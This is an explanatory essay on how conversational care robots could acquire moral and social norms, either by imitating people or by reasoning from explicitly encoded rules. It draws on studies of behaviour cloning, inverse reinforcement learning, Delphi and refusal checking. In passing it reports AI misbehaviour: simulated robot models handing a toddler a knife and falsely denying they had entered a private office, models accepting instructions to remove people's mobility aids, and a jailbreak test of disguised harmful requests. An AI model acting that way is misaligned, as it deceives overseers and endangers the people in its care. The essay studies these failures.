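# Imitation, explicit reasoning and encoded norms in conversational robots

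## Conversational robots, norms and the two ways to teach them

A conversational robot is a physical robot that takes instructions and answers in ordinary language. Engineers want to use them in care homes, hospitals and private houses, where the people giving instructions are rarely engineers and much of the work is talking. Such a robot will eventually have to turn down a request, apologise for a mistake, advise someone against a plan or keep quiet about something it has overheard. So it needs moral and social words such as "should", "allowed", "sorry" and "private", and some grasp of when people use them.

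Some researchers think a robot can pick up most of that language by imitating what people say and do. Others think a robot needs norms that it represents explicitly and reasons from.

### How engineers build them now

Most working robots are not yet conversational. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a Google DeepMind post, Parada (2026) describes machines that follow a fixed program or a remote operator through a narrow, repetitive sequence of tasks.

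The newer design uses a language model, usually one that also takes in images and video, for speech and planning, and a learned policy for movement. The policy is a trained mapping from camera images and instructions to motor commands. It is commonly a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* defines as a model that combines image recognition, language processing and action control. Engineers often train these models on recordings of people steering a robot through a task, so imitation already shapes how the robot moves before anyone considers its manners.

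Google DeepMind makes models for both planning and movement. Its "embodied reasoning" models, the Gemini Robotics-ER line, do the planning. A company statement reprinted by Human Progress describes version 1.6 as the robot's high-level reasoning model, which can call a VLA as a tool just as it can call Google Search. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) adds that a robot's reasoning has to keep pace with the physical world in real time, a less pressing requirement for a chatbot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 now handles movement, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented it in November as the company's most capable VLA.

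The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that the ER model and Robotics 2.5 together ran a humanoid called Apollo 2 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line required. The ER model tracked the workflow while Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. They succeeded 96% of the time, though DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of several hundred harmful instructions disguised as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of these attacks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. These scores do not cover Robotics 2.5. In a robot of this design, the model that handles language does much of the refusing.

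Other engineers do without the second model and have a general language model control the body by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests this on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks. It succeeded every time on the toy piano and abacus tasks, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. None of the tasks required the robot to talk to anybody, so the score measures only physical skill.

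A language model that behaves well in text may behave much worse when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were written hypotheticals, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real house. Still, much of the newest evidence about moral language in machines comes from models answering in text, and this result means we can't assume that evidence applies to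 robots. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises a broader criticism that researchers at Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford made in *Science Robotics* in the spring, that work on aligning AI with human values falls dangerously short in robots.

### A visitor's question

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly woman in her home. It cooks, fetches things and reminds her to take her tablets, so it knows what the tablets are. While she is asleep, a visitor asks the robot what medicine she takes.

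The robot could name the drugs, falsely claim not to know, refuse without explanation, refuse and explain that she has not agreed to share this, or offer to ask her when she wakes. The right response depends on facts that are not in the question. A curious neighbour is not entitled to an answer. A daughter who fills the pill box every Sunday knows most of it already, though her mother may have started something new and asked the robot not to mention it. If the visitor is a paramedic and the woman is unconscious rather than asleep, withholding the answer could kill her.

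*The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, by the Tufts University computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, describes an elder-care robot whose patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before it gives any medication, but the connection is down. The drug would do no harm, so the robot can either break its instructions or let the patient suffer needlessly. Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision in daily life can turn into a moral one like this, so designers cannot list the moral situations in advance and deal with them one at a time.

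### What a norm is

A norm is a standard for what members of a community must, may or must not do in a given context, and they expect one another to follow it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give a definition that an engineer can use. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action A in a context C, which counts as a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it too.

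The two conditions correspond to an old distinction in psychology between descriptive norms, which concern what people do, and injunctive norms, which concern what they think people should do. Many people take milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of each other, so Malle and colleagues call it a widespread preference, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm. What people do and what they think people should do usually match, but they can differ, for instance when a community goes on demanding something that fewer and fewer of its members do. If the staff of a care agency chatted about clients' prescriptions over lunch while all agreeing that nobody should, a robot that learned from those conversations would learn to discuss prescriptions too.

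Norms also depend heavily on context. When Malle's group asked people what one ought to do in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. Context includes the place, the hour, who is present and each person's role, which is what separates the neighbour from the paramedic. Among the eight norms people named most often for a scene, agreement fell from 94% for the most common to 21% for the eighth. These are early findings from the group's own work, but they suggest that a household robot would need a large and uneven stock of norms.

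Norms also differ in strength. English has terms for these differences, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required", and people largely agree on their order. Malle and colleagues propose a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. Strength matters most when norms conflict. In home care, confidentiality is a strong norm but saving a life is a stronger one, and a robot that gave both equal weight would have no basis for choosing between them when the paramedic asked.

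### Why competence includes words

Norms are only one part of the moral competence a robot would need. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divided human moral competence into four components: a system of norms with the language and concepts for talking about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. They asked how an artificial agent could have each. In a later version they list five elements: two things the robot has (norms and a moral vocabulary) and three things it does (judging behaviour against norms, acting in line with them, and communicating about them).

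A conversational robot needs the vocabulary of norms as much as the norms themselves, because people use words to respond when something goes wrong, or seems to. They object, ask for reasons, justify themselves, apologise and promise to do better. If the home-care robot met the visitor's question with silence, the visitor could reasonably think its microphone was broken. The answer "She hasn't told me I may share that" reveals no more about the resident than silence would, but it tells the visitor that the robot lacks permission. The robot also needs this vocabulary to be corrected. When the resident wakes and tells it that the matter was none of the man's business, it cannot understand the correction without the vocabulary of blame and permission.

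When Malle and Scheutz drew up their framework, engineers still had to build a robot's vocabulary. Current language models already have that vocabulary, so a robot that uses one can apologise fluently from the start. The doubt is now about what underlies the apology.

### Imitation learning and norm encoding

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the actions or words of human demonstrators. A language model learns from demonstrations in the form of text, and its basic training task is to predict what comes next in that text. A robot taught this way would answer the visitor much as the carers in its examples answered visitors.

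Norm encoding means storing norms in a form that the system can consult, compare and cite, such as logical rules. It usually accompanies explicit reasoning, in which the system reaches a decision by applying the stored norms to the facts of the case, in steps that a person can inspect. Such a robot would look up the norm on medical information, check whether the resident has consented or an emergency overrides the norm, and answer or refuse accordingly. It could then name the norm it had used.

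Two older distinctions resemble this one, and writers often conflate all three. The first, from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009), concerns where the norms come from. In top-down approaches, designers start from an ethical theory or a set of principles and build a machine to apply it, while in bottom-up approaches the machine acquires its standards through learning or trial and error.

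The philosopher James Moor sorted machines by their ethical status instead, and Scheutz applies his scheme to robots. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, like a coffeemaker that serves coffee too hot. An implicit ethical agent has precautions built into its design, but these can fail in situations its designers did not foresee. Scheutz imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up with a cat sitting on it, causing the cat to leap off and sprain its ankle. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information about a situation and reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, and engineers can leave this type aside. Scheutz wants robots to be explicit ethical agents, arguing that a human carer facing the painkiller dilemma would reason with obligations, duties and norms.

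The home-care robot example shows how the three distinctions can vary independently. The robot might come to withhold information from the neighbour in the following five ways.

| What makes the robot keep the medicine private | Origin of the norm | Can the robot consult and cite a stored norm? | Moor's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reproduces the replies of carers in its training examples | Bottom-up, by imitation | No | Implicit, arguably |
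| It gave such answers before, and people scolded it | Bottom-up, by trial and error | No | Implicit, arguably |
| Its designers gave its speech system no access to the medicine records | Top-down | No | Implicit |
| Its designers wrote a confidentiality rule, which it checks | Top-down | Yes | Explicit |
| It watched carers, worked out the rule and stored it | Bottom-up | Yes | Explicit |

So bottom-up learning need not be imitation, and a top-down design need not encode any norm in the robot. The last row describes existing research. Malle and colleagues point to algorithms that learn explicit norms from observed behaviour and can then recognise when two of them conflict. The first row is awkward because a language model trained only on examples can still cite a confidentiality norm, as the people in its examples did. It would then sound like an explicit agent, whether or not the norm affected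 its decision.

### Three separate questions

Imitation is only one way a robot could acquire norms. Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence from which people learn them: direct instruction, the behaviour of others, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. Prohibitions are hard to learn from behaviour alone, because people who obey them usually do nothing an observer would notice. A robot that learns by watching could follow a discreet carer for a year without learning whether disclosure is forbidden or the subject just never came up. A model trained on text has more evidence, because people write prohibitions down and complain in writing when others break them.

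Malle and colleagues object that systems which learn only from patterns of behaviour or from sanctions acquire no norms, only a habit of acting in accordance with them. Such a system can report that an action came out best, but it cannot identify which norm made it so or detect a conflict between two norms. The objection was aimed at the learning algorithms of 2019 and needs to be tested again on language models, whose output at least reads as though they had norms. Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid system that starts with norms provided by its designers and can learn more.

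Someone judging the resulting robot can compare its answer with what a person would have said, ask whether it gave that answer because of the morally relevant considerations, or examine its design to establish what it will do in untried cases. Judges using different methods can reach different verdicts on the same robot. All five robots in the table could give the neighbour the same courteous refusal, and a judge who read only that reply would have to rate them equally. But with the paramedic at the door, the robot whose speech system has no access to the records cannot help. The robot with the written rule will help if its designers included an exception for emergencies. The imitator's response will depend on its examples and how it generalises from them.

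## Learning moral language from human examples

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Engineers record what a demonstrator did in many situations and train a model to give the same actions a high probability in those situations. Write *s* for a situation, *a* for what the demonstrator did in it, and π(a | s; θ) for the probability the model gives to that action, where θ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. Training searches for the θ that makes this sum as large as possible:

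log π(a₁ | s₁; θ) + log π(a₂ | s₂; θ) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ; θ)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the model with the highest total is the one that makes the whole record most likely. Suppose a care agency has 20 recordings of visitors asking about a resident's medicine, and the carer refused to answer every time. A model that gives refusal a probability of 0.6 would reproduce all 20 refusals about 4 times in 100,000, while one that gives it 0.9 would do so about 12 times in 100. Training therefore pushes the probability of refusal towards 1, although the formula has no term for privacy or for whether the carers were right.

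Language models start out with the same objective. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word (or piece of a word), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers use the same objective on a smaller set of conversations containing the replies they want. The user's message is now the situation, and the model learns the reply word by word. "I'm sorry, I can't share that" is a cloned action in the same sense as a cloned arm movement. Commercial models then go through further training that rewards answers people rate highly, so modern chatbots are not trained by imitation alone.

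### Working out what the demonstrator wants

A carer who always walks round the left side of the bed may be avoiding a chair. A robot trained by behaviour cloning copies the route and keeps taking it after someone moves the chair. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the carer's goal instead. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) treats both methods as attempts to reverse-engineer "proper" behaviour from human examples.

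Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, describe learning from examples formally. The robot has a model of its surroundings, which gives the possible states, the possible actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. It also has recordings of someone acting there. It is not given the reward function, which assigns a number to each step according to how desirable it is, so it must find one under which the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible. The robot can then use that function to plan its own actions, even in situations the demonstrator never met.

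One attraction of learning from human examples is that nobody has to write the reward by hand. The AI news site AIhub gives the example of training a language model to always be polite, where it is extremely hard to specify a reward that the model can't maximise in unintended ways. Stuart Russell and others therefore proposed inverse reinforcement learning to align machines with human values.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that a robot cannot learn morality solely by inferring rewards from human behaviour. In their example, a shopper with $50 sees a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to them. A shoplifter keeps the full $60 but faces a penalty of 100 if caught, so stealing has a higher expected payoff than buying when the chance of being caught is below about 30%. A robot that watched such a shopper would infer a reward function that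 favours theft, and could not tell that the shopper was a bad example.

They also pointed out that a robot learning by observation can't control what it sees. It may never see anyone near the situations that matter most, partly because norms exist to keep people out of them. Even if it sees the right action in every situation, it learns what to do but not why.

Kasenberg and colleagues' third criticism is that standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, whereas many norms depend on what happened earlier. They showed the problem in a small simulation, where a care robot must provide care if the person's last signal gave consent and stop if it withdrew consent. Each signal had a 10% chance of occurring at any time step, and the state recorded only the signal of that moment, so between signals the robot could not tell whether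 it had consent. The robot learned from 30 runs of 30 steps by a correct demonstrator. In every one of 500 trials, it did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of time steps, either caring without consent or withholding care the person wanted.

The obvious reply is to add the person's current preference to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a designer who knows in advance which parts of the past matter to a norm practically knows the norm already, and that a robot that stored the entire past would never meet the same state twice. This answer is fair for robots of that kind but weaker against language models, which condition each reply on the whole conversation so far. If the resident said an hour ago that her neighbour may know about her tablets, and that text is still in the model's context window, the input includes the relevant history without anyone having selected it. Kasenberg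 and colleagues acknowledged that a recurrent neural network might store such information in its hidden states, though this would make the system harder to interpret.

The demonstration also tells us less about the alternative than about the method Kasenberg and colleagues criticised. They favoured inferring norms from behaviour as logical formulas. Such a formula can express the consent rule, but they admitted that their search would take a long time to find it.

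Other researchers tried to repair inverse reinforcement learning. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that different norms apply in different contexts. For instance, a privacy norm applies when a domestic robot enters a bathroom where someone may be present. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews the 2017 critique alongside later work that learns norms from observed behaviour and states them in temporal logic. So the critics still supported learning from people but objected to leaving what the robot learned in the form of a reward.

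### The case for imitation

The argument for imitation usually begins with the number of norms. Malle's group found that nearly all the norms people named for everyday scenes applied to only one scene, and any list made from such answers leaves out the norms nobody thought to mention. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, describe a new employee's first day in a care home. She has to learn things that aren't in the staff handbook, such as where she can walk without disturbing residents, when anyone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, add that norms vary from group to group and can shift within a single episode of interaction, which would quickly make a written list out of date.

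The next premise is that children learn many norms by watching. They even copy adult actions that serve no visible purpose. Several of the psychologists Wynn and colleagues review think children do this because they take the actions to be norms. But children copy fewer of these actions when copying has a drawback for them. Adults also correct, scold and explain, so watching accounts for a good deal of what children learn, but certainly not all.

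Language models learned to use words like "sorry" and "promise" fluently by predicting text. Nobody gave them a definition of "sorry" or a theory of promising. This ought to settle any doubt that a machine can acquire moral vocabulary from examples.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give another reason to learn from human examples. Someone who writes rules for a machine must decide which principles to include, and so puts a lot of their own morality into it. Learning from many people's views of simple, familiar cases leaves less to the designer's discretion, though the authors concede that somebody still chooses the people and the cases.

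I cautiously conclude that a conversational robot needs examples, because no other practical source provides so much detail. The premises do not establish whether examples are enough.

### Robots that learned to say "no"

"No" is among the first ten words that children use, but it is hard to learn by pointing because there is no object to point at. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire taught it to Deechee, an iCub humanoid robot the size of a small child. *Robots That Say “No”* (Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv, 2017) describes the first experiment, in which ten people each spent five sessions of about five minutes teaching Deechee the names of shapes printed on cardboard boxes. The participants did not know that the study was about negation.

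Deechee had likes and dislikes, which the researchers reshuffled between sessions. It smiled and reached for a box it liked, but frowned and turned its head away from one it disliked. Teachers tended to comment on these reactions, with remarks such as "No, you don't like that". After each session, software picked out the most emphasised word in each utterance, judging by pitch, energy and length. It stored that word with what the robot had been perceiving and doing at the time, and with a number between −1 and 1 for the robot's motivation. In the next session, Deechee spoke a stored word when its state resembled the one saved with that word. Deechee started with no vocabulary and learned every word from its own teacher.

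A second experiment, reported in *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2018), tested an old hypothesis that toddlers learn "no" from being forbidden things. For the first three sessions, the researchers marked about half the boxes as forbidden and asked ten teachers to push the robot's arm back if it reached for one, which made the robot's motivation negative. Prohibitions were the richest source of "no". They made up 21% of the teachers' negative utterances, and about 60% of them emphasized a negative word, a higher rate than for the other common types.

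Yet the robot used negation worse. Judges found its negative words appropriate about 30% of the time, compared with 65–70% in the first experiment. The researchers traced this to the timing of the prohibitions. Only 18% came while the teacher was restraining the arm. In 46% the teacher never touched the arm, and in another 12% the teacher spoke before touching it. Many teachers held the box out of reach instead. As a result, Deechee often heard "no" while it was reaching for an object in a positive motivational state, and it stored the word with that state.

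The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, since agreement between the two judges was at the low end of what researchers accept. But it is clear enough that the teachers' words were fine and that the robot learned the wrong use because it recorded the wrong circumstances with them. Förster and colleagues suggest a learner that has goals and becomes frustrated when someone blocks them, which would add reinforcement learning to a system that had learned only by association.

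Deechee's "no" was also limited in meaning. The robot could express something like not wanting a box, but it could not represent that a box was off limits. A home-care robot that refuses to name a resident's tablets needs this sense of prohibition. These experiments are still among the few covered here in which a physical robot learned a refusal word from people, and most of the work that follows is based on text.

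### Delphi

Delphi was a large-scale attempt to learn moral judgement from examples. The Allen Institute for AI released it as a paper and a public web demonstration on 14 October 2021. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) recounts that social media users began posting its answers almost immediately.

The 2025 journal version describes Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters that the researchers trained on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. A user typed in a situation and received a short verdict. Delphi judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. It classed throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. On situations it had not seen, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 matched them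 60.2% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%. Those models are several generations old, so the gap doesn't show how Delphi compares with current systems.

The 92.8% measures how well Delphi predicted the judgements of a particular set of people, most of them educated, white and American. If those people were mistaken about something, a correct answer from Delphi would have counted as an error. Jiang and colleagues say they do not endorse the judgements in the collection, and they report that the system has pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness.

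Jiang and colleagues modelled the project on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which was to collect people's judgements on many cases and look for the pattern behind them. Rawls later came to think that moral theory must also work from the top down, with principles of justice that can overrule widely held judgements. Jiang and colleagues think the same applies to machines, and they say Delphi completes only the bottom-up half. They call for top-down constraints even though they built the largest system of this sort and had every reason to defend it.

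### Picking up a rule nobody states

Delphi's examples came with verdicts, but the care-home employee has to work out the rules from what people around her do and whom they frown at. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether language models can do this. Both used invented, arbitrary norms so that a model could not succeed by recalling its training data. The models were not trained further during the main tests, so they had to learn the norms from the session itself.

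Li and colleagues put a newcomer into a small simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop laid out on a grid. The other inhabitants follow a hidden norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape of queue to form. Anyone who breaks it gets a public red X. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and revise its belief about the norm. It must then complete two errands in new situations without breaking the norm.

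Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 55.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.0%. The errands themselves were easy, since Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them when norm violations were ignored. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm rather than following it. The human score of 88.0% uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the tasks rather than how well they do on average.

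The models learned mainly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and hardly anything from seeing others behave properly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It then saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the rule only when its own next move was penalized. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own feedback. A care robot that learned the way the models did would have to offend each resident itself before it learned what bothered them.

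Fine-tuning a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves raised its score on new norms from zero to only 13.7%, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching.

Wynn and colleagues used conversation instead of a grid. A newcomer joins a group of models discussing difficult exam questions, and the group answers only those who follow its norm. One norm was to write "brimble" in place of "because". A newcomer that breaks the norm gets the reply "No response." and can't draw on the others' reasoning. Newcomers given only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when the model was a Claude Sonnet. Adding a separate component to infer the norm and edit the newcomer's messages helped a good deal, but how much it helped varied by norm.

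The researchers then gave individual members of the group harmless habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real norm best also tended to copy the most habits. One system's written summary of the norm listed the required symbol, another member's favourite symbol and two irrelevant words, as if all four were compulsory. The researchers next limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. Children cut back on pointless copying when it becomes burdensome. The models' accuracy and their compliance with the real norm both fell steeply, which the researchers take as a sign that the models kept copying.

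These results conflict on whether language models can tell a community's rules from its irrelevant habits. Li and colleagues also added an irrelevant habit to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved perfectly. The model kept a perfect score on six of them and never mistook the habit for the rule. Perhaps a stronger model separates the two better, or the test was easy because the model had already mastered all eight norms. The two studies are hard to compare because the newcomer in the conversation study was a small model that relied on other models to edit its messages. I would not conclude that language models can only mimic, but both studies found that they make poor use of evidence about what a community enforces, which is the evidence a robot would have in a new house. Both studies also gave the models clearer evidence than a robot would get in a house, where disapproval may be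 a pause or a look.

### What twenty refusals leave open

Go back to the 20 recordings. The carers may have been following the rule "never tell visitors", or the rule "tell visitors only with the resident's consent". Suppose that no resident had consented in any of the 20 cases. Then both rules predict all 20 refusals, and each gives the record a probability of 1. Bayes' theorem says how the odds between the rules should change:

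odds after = odds before × (probability of the record under "never tell" ÷ probability of the record under "only with consent") = odds before × 1

Someone who thought "never tell" three times as likely as a rule that allows telling with permission should still think so after watching the recordings, and twenty thousand more refusals of the same kind would not change that. The behaviour-cloning formula does not distinguish the rules either, because a model that will go on to obey one can score exactly as well on these recordings as a model that will obey the other. If the daughter arrives with her mother's permission, one robot will tell her about the new prescription and the other will turn her away, but the recordings cannot show which robot the agency has bought.

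The problem also arises with ordinary rules. Arnold and colleagues note that a carer who calls a nurse for someone in pain and a carer who holds the person's hand may be following the same norm. So a robot can infer too many norms as well as too few.

But one informative case is enough to break the tie. Suppose a recording shows a carer telling a visitor whom the resident had authorised. If this has a 2% chance of happening under "never tell", as a lapse, and a 98% chance under "only with consent", the recording multiplies the odds in favour of the consent rule by 49. Text contains many such cases, as well as people explaining why they kept a secret or complaining that somebody else did not. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about confidentiality before it sees any carer, so it already has expectations about the rule when it processes the 20 recordings. It may also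 ask the resident, which none of the formulas above allows for.

The reply works where the wider text and the particular house agree. Where they differ, the text the model read earlier settles the question, and nobody at the agency chose that text. In experiments on model specification midtraining, models learned different lessons from the same examples depending on which document of principles they had read first. A deciding case also doesn't help if the learner ignores it. In the simulated community, those 173 unpunished moves ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol's belief, but the model kept it.

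Writing the rule down would remove the ambiguity between the two candidates, but the designer could still pick the wrong one. "Never tell visitors" is explicit, yet it would fail the paramedic. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that neither the logic-based nor the data-based proposals had addressed how to capture it.

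### Faults in the record

Suppose the carers refused 18 times and gossiped twice, in situations that look alike to the model. If the model refuses with probability p, the probability of this record is p¹⁸ × (1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0.9. A robot that samples its replies from the best-fitting model will therefore disclose someone's medicine to one visitor in ten. This happens because the model has learned the carers' conduct exactly, including the gossip they would be ashamed of.

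Arnold and colleagues recall a cruder, well-known failure: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and soon sounded like a fervent Nazi supporter. Prejudice that a whole crowd shares is harder to notice because no single example stands out. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks that a robot might face, such as deciding whom to trust. Models rated "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people, and some accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. These results show how prejudice in language could affect the way a robot treats people, but the tests used only text and models that are now old, and they don't isolate imitation as the cause.

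Defenders of imitation can answer that nobody has to train on raw conduct. An agency could delete the two lapses. It could also use people's judgements of what carers should do, as Delphi did, which moves the data from descriptive norms towards injunctive ones. Fine-tuning on chosen conversations already involves this kind of selection, as does the later training on ratings.

These measures help, and I think they meet the objection about gossiping carers. But whoever deletes the lapses identifies them using a confidentiality norm that came from outside the recordings. That norm is then written into the instructions for the people who clean the data, even if the robot never receives a copy. Selectors can also remove only the faults they notice, and an example that reflects a prejudice they share will look good to them. Even a faultless record of human carers may be the wrong target if people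 expect different conduct from a robot.

### Words without the concern behind them

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a different complaint in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, written while Bing and Bard were new. They argue that people in ordinary life are bound by norms rather than just conforming to them. Someone who says the wrong thing feels shame, loses friends and may have to apologise in public. A chatbot has no reputation to protect, and conforms only loosely by predicting how the conversation would go, until a change of prompt moves it to a different script. It may apologise for a mistake without understanding it, or for a correct answer if the user insists it was wrong.

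Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote about chatbots that declared love to strangers and called a reporter ugly, and they predicted that programmers would always be behind the people trying to break the system. Gemini 4 Argon has since resisted nearly all the disguised instructions in Google DeepMind's robot test. This does not affect their main claim, which is about what lies behind the words, because a better score does not reveal that.

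How much it matters depends on what people need from the robot. Browning and LeCun mention the bored clerk who follows the script of his job without much feeling. Nobody minds, so long as he does the job properly and someone can hold him to account if he doesn't. A company that sells care robots has a reputation to protect and can be sued, and it can respond to that pressure by retraining the machine. Browning and LeCun concede that companies already work hard at this, though they think it will always come too late.

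In the simulated community, the stronger language models sometimes corrected their beliefs after being punished, but they soon stopped improving and continued to break the norm. They learned less from seeing others punished, whereas a human employee would learn not to gossip from seeing a colleague sacked for it. None of these experiments could show whether the models felt anything like shame. Deechee had a number for its displeasure and said "no" when the number fell. This connects the word to something other than language, but it is hardly evidence that Deechee felt displeasure.

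A resident can reasonably ask whether the robot will still act on what it says when circumstances change. The evidence from simulated robots is not encouraging, because the Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested behaved much worse when controlling a robot than they did in writing.

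## Writing norms down and reasoning from them

With norm encoding, somebody states a norm and the robot works out from it what to do. Scheutz (2017) argued in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that robots in human settings risk causing harm unless they meet people's normative expectations. Scheutz added that no cognitive architecture (the software that joins a robot's perception, memory, reasoning and action) had even rudimentary moral competence at that time. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) gave two more reasons for explicit norms. A robot needs a norm to cite when it has to justify itself to someone who blames it. It should also be able to learn a new norm from a single spoken instruction, since nobody can install every norm in advance.

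### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The usual notation comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory or allowed. O(p) means that p is obligatory, P(p) that it is permitted and F(p) that it is forbidden. Forbidding something amounts to requiring its opposite, so F(p) is the same as O(not p). A vertical bar adds the context in which the norm holds. The home-care robot's rule about medicine would be:

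F(tell | no consent)

Malle and colleagues note that an ordinary "if … then" has unattractive properties when people reason about duties, although it looks simpler. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. A robot in a kitchen would therefore have to accept the statement "if the robot is in a library, it must shout."

Most everyday norms have exceptions. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, an exception is a second norm that permits the opposite of the first under some condition. It defeats the first norm when the robot can infer from what it knows that the condition holds. For example, the permission P(tell | emergency) would defeat the rule above once the robot knew that there was an emergency.

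### What a robot checks before it obeys

The visitor's question is a request for action, because it asks the robot to tell the visitor something. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that a request has to meet before a robot accepts it. The right-hand column gives examples for the home-care robot.

| Condition | What the robot has to establish | A request that fails |
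|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do this | "Give her an injection", when it has no such routine |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to | "Carry her upstairs" |
| Priority and timing | Whether it can do it now | "Make some tea", while it is helping her walk |
| Social role | Whether the speaker's role obliges it to obey | "Erase today's records", from a visitor |
| Permissibility | Whether doing it would break a norm | "Tell me what she takes" |

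Their program runs the checks in a slightly different order. It first decides whether the person has asked for anything at all. Then it looks for a stored plan, and if it finds none, the robot says that it does not know how. Next it tests role and permissibility together, with this rule:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone → adopt X as a goal

The robot must do what a supervisor wants, except for a few commands that only an administrator can give. But if an action might harm anyone, the robot is allowed not to do it, so an unsafe command fails even when it comes from a supervisor. The robot starts to act only after these checks, and it may then find that it can't carry out the command.

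Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, at the edge of a raised surface. A person told it to walk forward. The robot had no information about the edge, so the command passed the safety test, and the walking routine began by switching on the sonar. The sonar detected no support ahead, and the robot replied that it could not walk for that reason. The person repeated the command. The robot now had the edge in its memory, so the safety rule stopped the command before the routine started, and the robot objected, "But, it is unsafe." The person promised to catch it. The robot recorded an exception and walked when it was next told to.

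The robot refused the same command in two different ways because a different check failed each time. The wording of each refusal came from whichever fact had made the check fail, although Briggs and Scheutz wrote by hand the code that turns such facts into sentences. This was a demonstration on a real robot, not a trial, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

The robot also accepted the person's promise to catch it without checking. A visitor who says "She told me I could know" is likewise asking to be believed, and a home-care robot would need a further rule about who can grant an exception. Its designers would also have to define more roles. Under the rule above, the robot adopts only goals it is obliged to adopt, so a guest with no recognised role could not get a glass of water from it.

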